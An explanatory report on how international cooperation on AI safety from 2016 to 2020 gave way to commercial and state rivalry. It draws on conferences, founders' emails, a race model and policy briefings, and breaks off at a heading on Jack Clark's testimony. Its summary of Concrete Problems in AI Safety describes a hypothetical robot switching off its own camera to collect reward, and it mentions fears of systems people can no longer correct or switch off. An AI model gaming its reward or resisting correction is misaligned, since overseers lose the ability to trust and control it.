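# International cooperation on AI safety from 2016 to 2020 and the turn to rivalry

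## What cooperation on AI safety meant

Between about 2016 and 2020, technology companies, researchers and governments signed shared principles for artificial intelligence (AI), founded joint bodies and described keeping the technology safe as a common task. A few years later, much of the discussion and policy treated AI as a contest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) identifies two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China.

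It is harder to establish how cooperative the earlier years were than to show that rivalry followed. Much of the case for cooperation rests on the memories of people who took part. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Could End In Disaster, Warns Former DeepMind Executive* reports, for example, that Verity Harding, a former policy lead at the AI company DeepMind, recalls research built on global collaboration. Whether there was a cooperative period at all, how deep it went and what ended it depend partly on the meaning of the words "safety", "cooperation" and "race", which people at the time used loosely.

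### The companies and governments involved

A laboratory here means an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google has owned since 2014. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. The large American technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) had the money, the computing power and many of the best-known researchers. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, had research centres in both China and Silicon Valley.

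The US government had jurisdiction over most of these companies, and it could use export controls, the rules on which goods and knowledge may go abroad, to decide who could buy advanced American technology. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI. Britain was home to DeepMind and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. France, under President Emmanuel Macron, tried to attract AI laboratories and worked with Canada on a permanent international body for AI. Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017, according to Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*.

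Two international organisations appear repeatedly in this report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, consists mostly of rich democracies and does not include China. The United Nations includes nearly every state, so its texts have wider reach but take longer to negotiate.

### What "AI safety" covered

A commonly cited account of AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. It discusses accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. It notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean the work of reducing the risk of such accidents.

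"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is quicker, or switches off its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The designer may instead have the right objective but be unable to check often whether the robot is meeting it. Nobody will answer a question about every stray object on the floor, so the robot has to guess which ones are rubbish. Accidents may also come from the learning process itself, as when the robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or when behaviour it learned on a factory floor does harm in an office.

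None of this requires a machine more intelligent than people. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative, and they distanced themselves somewhat from what they called the futurist community, which worried about superintelligent systems. That community's main centres were the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Its researchers saw the central danger as loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct a system or switch it off.

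Amodei and colleagues also separated research on accidents from work on privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and economic policy, which they called urgent but listed as "related problems". By their definition, a program that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race is a fairness problem, and a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank is an abuse problem. Other people counted all of these as "safety", or treated safety as part of "AI ethics".

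Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), described open hostility between people who worked on present harms and people who worked on long-term risks. The first group called the long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some in the second thought their own subject was far more important than any present harm. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), doubted that the problems divided so neatly into present and long-term ones. Surveillance, job losses and military uses may grow with the technology, and a society that handles them badly will be more vulnerable to later problems.

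The division between safety and ethics researchers has nevertheless lasted. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat the problem as one of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice.

A company engineer, a civil-rights lawyer and a diplomat could all endorse the period's agreements on "safe" AI and mean different things by the word. Stix and Maas saw this as an advantage. They recommended what legal theorists call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on practical steps without agreeing on the reasons for them. But when a text means something different to each signatory, they can't easily hold each other to it.

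### Five forms of cooperation, by cost

Cooperation means that parties act together, or accept limits together, to get a result that each prefers to what it would get alone. Keohane's *After Hegemony*, a standard work of international relations, distinguishes it from harmony, where each party's own interest already leads it to do what the others want. Similar conduct is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. For example, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they had no common benchmark. Each company may have set its thresholds only because doing so suited its own interests.

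A second test is the depth of an agreement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured depth by how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that every state obeys may be a success, or it may have required no change in their behaviour.

Cooperation on AI safety can take five forms, here in rough order of what they cost the parties.

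| Form | What each party gives up | What one would expect to find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing research | Some of its lead in knowledge | Joint papers, published methods, released code |
| Agreeing principles | Little, apart from embarrassment if it breaks its word | A signed text without penalties |
| Joint bodies | Money, staff time, some control of the agenda | A budget, a secretariat, work that members use |
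| Mutual inspection | Secrecy | Outsiders with access, and their findings |
| Binding limits | Freedom to do something it wanted to do | A duty, a way to detect breaches, a penalty |

Researchers share much of their work without any agreement between their employers. *Concrete Problems* had authors from Google's research group Google Brain, from OpenAI and from two universities. One of them, Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, now runs Anthropic, which competes with both companies. Sharing is riskier when the results are useful for something other than safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour. It makes models both safer and better at their tasks, so whoever is ahead may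 help a rival catch up by sharing such a method. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon are also difficult to share, because they touch on state secrets.

Even enemies can benefit from sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons.

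Most international texts on AI are non-binding principles that states or companies endorse. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" to mean that parties acknowledge a shared view and then pursue it separately. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed, is an example. Bucknall and colleagues reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as the tests that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes ran together on an AI model.

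Joint bodies make that kind of work possible but do not guarantee it. The early example in AI is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large American technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice. Outside AI, rival powers share the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that Bucknall and colleagues note is nine years behind schedule. A joint body can long outlive its founders' hopes for it, so its existence is weak evidence of deep cooperation. Working together also carries a risk, because one partner could plant a backdoor in infrastructure that both will use.

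Under mutual inspection, the parties begin to give up things they would normally guard. Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the country being overflown could examine the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests, which helped later arms-control agreements. An AI inspector would need to see models, training records or data centres, which companies protect as trade secrets and governments increasingly protect as strategic assets. Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that research into methods for verifying claims about AI may be among the safer things for rivals to do together.

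Climate policy illustrates the difference between principles and binding limits. The UN's framework convention on climate change encouraged countries to stabilise their emissions, while the later Kyoto Protocol gave certain developed countries numerical targets. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

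Companies can also agree to limits by contract, but contracts change. When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. DeepMind has since restructured, and armed forces now buy its technology.

The order of the five forms is only approximate, because a party gives up less by accepting a binding ban on something nobody plans to do than by handing a competitor a valuable training method. Assessing an agreement therefore requires asking both which form it took and, following Downs and colleagues, what the parties would have done anyway.

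### Commercial races, races between states and arms races

In a race, each party speeds up because it fears that another will get there first. Parties can compete without racing. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers, but neither skips an oven inspection for fear that the other will be first to invent something.

In a commercial race, companies compete for profit, and the best measures of who is ahead are revenue and market share, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, described companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers. It also described the beginning of a race between states, as governments such as China's announced that they meant to lead the world in AI. States want economic strength and influence as well as weapons, so they can race for years without any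 change in military budgets.

"Arms race" has a narrower meaning. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires that rivalry between two or more states drive abnormally fast growth in their military spending. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. Scharre cited an outside estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even if all of that had been new spending that year, it would have raised the department's total spending by less than 1 per cent.

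By Wallace's definition, Scharre was right about 2020. But the definition is based on total military budgets, so it could miss a rapid shift towards AI within a budget that hardly grows. Scharre conceded that military AI is hard to count because it does not come in units like ships or missiles. Others use the term "arms race" more freely. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, for example, treats an arms race in AI-powered military technology as already under way.

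Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. His main worry for safety was that armed forces would field systems before they had finished testing them. He cited the American V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. That pressure came from a domestic funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the example illustrates the danger of rushed testing but not how often rivalry causes such haste. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, likewise said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

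People can also talk of an arms race when there is none. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which might encourage developers to cut corners or make conflict more likely. Arms-race framing, or describing AI as a contest for military or national supremacy, can affect policy even if the description is inaccurate. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, as calling military AI a race in which "speed wins", and as accepting imperfectly aligned systems, which may not do quite what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving slowly.

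Countries can race and cooperate at the same time. Brookings uses the word "co-opetition" for countries that agree on basic rules and compete within them, and the United States shared its nuclear safety devices with Moscow during the nuclear arms race. Cooperation on AI safety therefore did not necessarily end when politicians began to speak of an AI race. Better evidence of its end would be the point at which the parties withdrew things they had previously shared, funded or opened to one another.

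## 2015 to early 2017: researchers and companies promise to avoid a race

In January 2017, after two years of meetings and open letters, leading AI researchers endorsed a principle that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. During those years, some of the people involved were also trying hard to beat one another.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

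The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had set up in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the scientific organising committee with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether a machine might improve itself so fast that people lost control of it. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, spoke on the last of these, and Google's general counsel joined the panel on law.

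The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not share one another's remarks without permission. These rules probably helped people speak more frankly, but they also mean that later accounts of the mood rely largely on memory. The open letter that accompanied the conference is the strongest evidence of what the participants agreed on.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of possible topics. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Signatories included the DeepMind founders, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, a vice-president of IBM Research, the chief executive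 of the chip maker Nvidia and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter.

The letter was easy to sign because its signatories agreed only that a certain kind of research was worth doing. It did not mention a race or ask any laboratory to slow down, share its work or admit inspectors.

The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a global research programme on keeping AI beneficial. The institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists sessions in California where grant holders presented their work two years later. Under Downs and colleagues' test of depth, the gift counts for more than the signatures because it paid for work that might not have happened otherwise.

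Chinese researchers had little part in this early discussion of AI's dangers, though they were active in the field. None of the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists a Chinese university, company or ministry as an employer, and neither does the letter's list of prominent signatories. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that Baidu's researchers, like those at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online.

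### OpenAI's two purposes

Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, were both in Puerto Rico. By the end of 2015 they were founding OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind, with Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, the president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator. Many of the founders' emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and through OpenAI's blog posts. A forum user gathered them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

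Altman raised the idea with Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and promised to support all regulation. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". By November he planned bylaws requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

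OpenAI's founders saw sharing AI and beating Google as compatible aims. If a powerful system was coming anyway, they wanted its first owner to be an organisation that would share the benefits. Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

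OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before the launch. On announcement day, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would soon make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI gave each member of its founding team an extra $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers. By February 2016, Brockman was reporting that one researcher OpenAI wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Musk told him to offer whatever was necessary, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

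Musk was already racing DeepMind, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". But the emails from these months are about salaries, recruits and prestige, and nobody in them suggests skipping safety work. Sutskever was calmer and told Musk that nobody could build general AI yet because the key ideas were missing. *Concrete Problems*, the joint paper by OpenAI and Google researchers, came out only four months after Musk's outburst.

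The emails are better evidence than recollections because they were written at the time, but they are a selection, with redactions, that came out of a bitter dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. The trial therefore did not settle what the founders owed one another.

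### How much OpenAI meant to share

At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview and attacked the idea in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The essay imagines a race between Dr Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr Good publishes her designs, Dr Amoral can download them and switch on a dangerous system while she is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

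Alexander accepted that sharing would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, since nobody could then use a monopoly on it to gain too much power. His objection depended on AI jumping suddenly from weak to superhuman. People in the field had also given him the impression that competition was already "heating up". He had hoped that the leading developers would cooperate well, but by December 2015 he had concluded that he was wrong.

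On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to this essay. Sutskever replied to Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

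So the founders had agreed within a month of the launch that their openness would be temporary. They did not keep this entirely secret, since in March Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker acknowledging that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But a reader of the launch interview would still have expected more openness than the founders had privately agreed to.

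Sutskever's point about recruitment applied to the whole industry. Bostrom observed that talented researchers wanted to publish because it built their reputations, so companies had a selfish reason to let them. Some of the openness that people later remembered as cooperation was therefore closer to what Keohane calls harmony, in which each party serves the others' interests simply by pursuing its own.

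### The mathematics of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of the danger of a race. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. Armstrong and Bostrom both attended the Puerto Rico conference.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a small μ lets a team win mainly by choosing less safety than its rivals.

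A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then face the same choice and settle on the same s. Imagine that one of them considers adding a tiny amount of safety, x. It wins one time in n, so the extra safety is worth x/n to it. But the extra safety also lowers its chance of winning by x/μ, and each victory that passes to a rival costs it e × s on average. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the loss, which gives

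s = μ / (ne)

with a maximum of 1. Take μ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and it ends in disaster four times in five. If those five teams minded losing much less, with e = 0.2, they would all choose full safety. Reducing hostility can therefore do as much good as reducing the number of competitors.

If every team can see the others' capability and e = 1, the runner-up would give up all its safety rather than lose, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead and still win. A team far ahead can be careful, but most leads are small. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

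| Teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | Winner's safety if no capabilities are known | Winner's average safety if all are known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Knowing how strong the competition is can therefore make a race more dangerous. In this example, the averages are just as low when each team knows only its own capability, because a strong team that knows it is strong takes different risks from one that has to guess its strength.

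The model leaves out much of what laboratories and governments do. Teams move once, so they can't watch each other, build trust or punish a broken promise. Capability is fixed at the start, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to increase theirs by hiring. Safety research never improves a system or helps a rival, there are no small accidents to learn from, and no government can intervene. In the model, every team also understands the risk perfectly, but a team that thinks the danger is exaggerated would cut corners even if it hardly minded losing.

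Still, the model helps to explain why OpenAI's founding divided people who shared its worries. A new laboratory raises the risk by adding a competitor, but it could also lower the risk if its rivals believed that its success would benefit everyone and so minded losing to it less. Musk's messages about DeepMind suggest that the founders' enmity was high. Bostrom added that publishing code and scientific results could make the competition so close that no team could win if its safety methods caused any delay. He favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, which would tighten the competition less.

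### The Partnership on AI and the White House report

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced a joint body, the Partnership on AI. Apple joined as a founding member the following January. The Partnership's first co-chairs were Horvitz of Microsoft and Suleyman of DeepMind, who had both helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

The founders gave the Partnership the tasks of developing good practice, improving public understanding of AI, and providing a place where companies and outsiders could discuss AI's effects. They said they did not intend it to lobby governments. Each founder was to contribute money and research, and companies were to hold only half the board seats. Early outside members included Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union.

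The Partnership on AI was a bigger commitment than signing a letter, since the companies funded it and gave outsiders a say in running it. But members did not have to submit a system for testing, delay a product or disclose an accident, and the Partnership could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The companies also had a self-interested reason to found it, since visible self-discipline might persuade legislators that regulation was unnecessary. The Partnership had no Chinese member until Baidu, whose membership it announced in 2018.

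In October 2016, two weeks after the Partnership's launch, a committee of US President Barack Obama's National Science and Technology Council issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report made 23 recommendations, two of them on engagement abroad. It recommended that the US government write a strategy for international engagement on AI, listing the subjects that needed it, and that it work more closely with foreign governments, international organisations, companies and universities to exchange information and support joint research.

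The committee thus treated other countries mainly as research partners, but it also wanted the government to monitor AI progress abroad, especially towards major milestones. A companion research plan from the same month noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles mentioning "deep learning", the technique behind most recent advances. The committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy, so its interest in safety was more about self-driving cars and drones than the fears discussed in Puerto Rico.

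The report proposed work for federal agencies but created no law, treaty or budget, so it barely bound the United States and did not bind any other country. Obama left office 100 days after its publication, which left the engagement strategy dependent on a successor who had taken no part in writing the report.

### Asilomar and the promise to avoid a race

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. CSER (2017) described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Altman and Amodei among the attendees. The meeting produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term questions.

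The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Two neighbouring principles call for healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers, and for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers.

Despite its heading, the race-avoidance principle allows a laboratory to try as hard as it likes to be first, provided that it keeps to safety standards. In 2017 the field had no agreed standards for advanced AI, so it was hard to say what would count as cutting corners. Nobody had the job of checking, and there was no penalty for breaking the principle.

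*Racing to the Precipice* also gives a reason for caution about the neighbouring principle, which did not distinguish between two kinds of transparency. Trust makes a race safer by lowering enmity. Transparency about how a system was tested may also help, by making promises easier to check, but transparency about how capable each team is can make a race more dangerous.

The principles nevertheless had wide support. Hassabis, Musk, Hawking and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, all signed, and the Future of Life Institute has counted 5,720 signatures. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles, and that California's legislature backed them unanimously in August 2018. It mentions no endorsements from research leaders at Chinese laboratories.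 A research leader's signature does not commit an employer, however. OpenAI later went further on its own, promising in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

The institute itself soon published doubts about how well the promise would hold. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an essay on the race-avoidance principle, Conn (2017) wrote that the first team to make a breakthrough would gain money, prestige and market power, so developers had "plenty of incentive to race".

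On 21 July 2017, Musk, who had signed the Asilomar principles, sent his OpenAI colleagues a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and he suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed. He proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company building both AI and hardware from 2018, and later, at an unspecified date, a government project. In these emails, written less than seven months after Asilomar, neither man proposed contacting anyone in China. OpenAI (2024) released the exchange to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company, so it had an interest in which emails it selected.

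## 2016 to 2019: how company policy teams briefed political leaders

By the time Musk and Brockman were writing to each other about China, AI companies were also hiring policy teams to explain the technology to officials and politicians and to argue for the companies' positions. Between 2016 and 2019 these teams were an important link between the laboratories and political leaders, so they had some influence over whether those leaders saw AI as a shared problem or as a contest. Parliamentary and congressional records contain part of what the teams said. Much of what else is known comes from former staff who spoke about it years later.

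### Why politicians needed the companies

Companies were hiring many of the experts whom governments might have asked for independent advice. Stephen Muggleton, a professor of computer science, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 that "companies like DeepMind" were "hoovering up quality people". In its report on robotics and AI, the committee also cited a warning in the journal *Nature* that this migration could leave universities temporarily without their best researchers, and so with fewer people to train students.

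The companies also held information that nobody else had. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told American legislators in April 2018 that firms developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and that little was known about where governments and businesses were using AI (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own source of technical advice, which produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995.

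The British government was slow to build its own expertise. In March 2015 it promised a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems, but a man who helped write the strategy behind the idea told the Science and Technology Committee that the council "did not happen". He blamed a change of government. The committee concluded in September 2016 that Britain had no strategy for the skills and investment that robotics and AI needed.

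Before leading DeepMind's policy team, Verity Harding was a special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister, and worked on digital privacy. In government she saw a gap between what elected representatives understood and what technology companies and the security services knew, which she described to TIME as a "democratic deficit". She said she moved to the industry to be more effective. Her move may have helped politicians get better briefings, but it also took an adviser who understood the subject out of government.

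Politicians also had sources outside the companies. The Science and Technology Committee heard from university researchers and the Future of Humanity Institute. The witness list in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* includes DeepMind, Google and IBM, but also Amnesty International and the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese government was therefore willing to contribute to a British parliamentary inquiry on AI, and the Lords were willing to hear from it, although sending written evidence takes a government very little effort. Witnesses from outside the companies could not show a politician an unreleased system or explain what a laboratory planned to build next.

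### What a policy team did

The simplest part of a policy team's job was the private briefing, in which staff explained what the technology could do and what might come next. The public usually learns what was said only if someone publishes an account. Written testimony, by contrast, records a company's position on a particular date, so anyone can later compare it with what the company did.

Policy staff also joined expert groups that drafted principles. Harding belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts in 2018 and 2019. According to *Verity Harding*, a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the network developed the first AI principles that the G20 countries signed. A company employee in such a group could correct technical mistakes before they reached ministers, but was also helping to write guidance for their own employer.

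The same people often held several of these positions. Harding co-founded DeepMind's research unit on ethics and society and the Partnership on AI, and *Verity Harding* (Jesus College, Cambridge) records that she was also the Partnership's treasurer. If DeepMind, the Partnership and the OECD's experts reached similar conclusions, that is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it seems, because some of the same people were involved in all three. This overlap may also explain how non-binding principles spread so quickly in these years.

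The Partnership also briefed politicians. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, testified at the same congressional hearing as Clark. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, called the Partnership a "unique and unprecedented multi-stakeholder body". Its founders had said they did not intend it to lobby governments, and answering a committee's questions isn't the same as lobbying for a bill. But legislators who turned to the Partnership for a view from outside the companies were hearing from an organisation that the companies had founded and helped to fund.

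People from technology companies later took on more formal roles in Washington. The most prominent was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who chaired a national commission on AI and security.

### DeepMind's briefings and Verity Harding's account

Harding is one of the main witnesses for the view that the early years were cooperative. In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, a WIRED interview, Khalili (2026) writes that Harding briefed politicians "from Barack Obama to Emmanuel Macron" between 2016 and 2020. This is the magazine's summary of her work. The article gives no date or place for a meeting with either man and does not describe what she told them. Obama left office in January 2017 and Macron became president that May, so either man may have been out of office when she briefed him.

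The best-known phrase in the interview is also ambiguous. In his introduction, Khalili quotes Harding as saying that AI research "was rooted in international cooperation". In the printed conversation, which WIRED edited for length, she says only that her own job rested on the idea that AI was exciting but also raised concerns that countries would handle better together. A policy team could sincerely believe this even if no governments were cooperating. She may have said both, but only the first would mean that cooperation was already happening.

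A briefing for less famous politicians is better documented. On 6 June 2016, three members of the Science and Technology Committee visited DeepMind's London offices, and the committee published a note of the visit with its report. Mustafa Suleyman gave the MPs an overview of the company's work, and Demis Hassabis then joined him to answer questions. The note does not mention Harding, but a policy team may arrange a visit and prepare the speakers without being named in the minutes.

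DeepMind spent much of the visit showing the MPs what AI could do. It explained that IBM's Deep Blue had examined 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2009 another program, Pocket Fritz, played better while searching fewer than 20,000 a second. The MPs watched a video of a DeepMind system that had taught itself to play Atari games. They also discussed AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go three months earlier with moves that commentators at first took for mistakes.

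The company's health division was developing an app to help hospital staff spot and treat patients with acute kidney injury. The company acknowledged that the app did not use AI, and the MPs recorded this.

The discussion of ethics and safety comes closest to supporting Harding's memory. DeepMind told the MPs that ethics and safety "must be paramount" and that it was talking to other AI companies about standards and good practice. The announcement of the Partnership on AI, less than four months later, suggests those talks were real. DeepMind also spoke about "safe exploration", which means letting a system learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. For further reading, the committee cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared two weeks after the visit.

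However, this cooperation was between companies, most of them American. The committee's list of topics does not include China, international agreements or a race between states. The note summarizes only one meeting, so Harding's team may well have raised international cooperation elsewhere. But the MPs do not seem to have come away with an especially internationalist message. They wrote in their report that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, and recommended a standing commission, with members from industry among others, to develop principles. They also described Britain as well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership" on the implications of AI.

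DeepMind continued to receive politicians, including the Lords' Artificial Intelligence Committee on 13 September 2017. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), one member said that the committee had visited the company, Microsoft's research laboratories in Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. These visits confirm that DeepMind regularly explained its work to legislators, but don't confirm the meetings with Obama and Macron.

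Harding's posts are easier to confirm. The University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding* describes her as DeepMind's first global head of public policy and lists her work for the OECD's expert network. In those positions she would have learned a good deal about what companies and officials were saying about cooperation, but less about what engineers did under commercial pressure or what military planners in Washington and Beijing were discussing.

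Harding also has reasons to remember the period as she does. Her job at DeepMind included presenting the company as responsible and cooperative. She now directs a Cambridge project that aims to offer an alternative to the story of an AI arms race, and according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*, she advises chief executives on AI strategy through her own firm. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published the project's anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, nine days before the WIRED interview. None of this makes her account false, and she also criticises her old industry, holding the major laboratories partly responsible for the later turn towards rivalry.

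Her book *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, March 2024) draws lessons from the space race, IVF and embryo research, and the internet, according to TIME. One of her examples is the UN Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted during the Cold War. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree on limits, but not that anyone was doing so for AI in 2017, when governments had no comparable agreement on AI.

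In BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding argues that people risk creating an AI arms race by describing one. Her book is part of her campaign against such talk. If she is right, what policy teams told politicians mattered a great deal.

### Jack Clark's testimony to Congress

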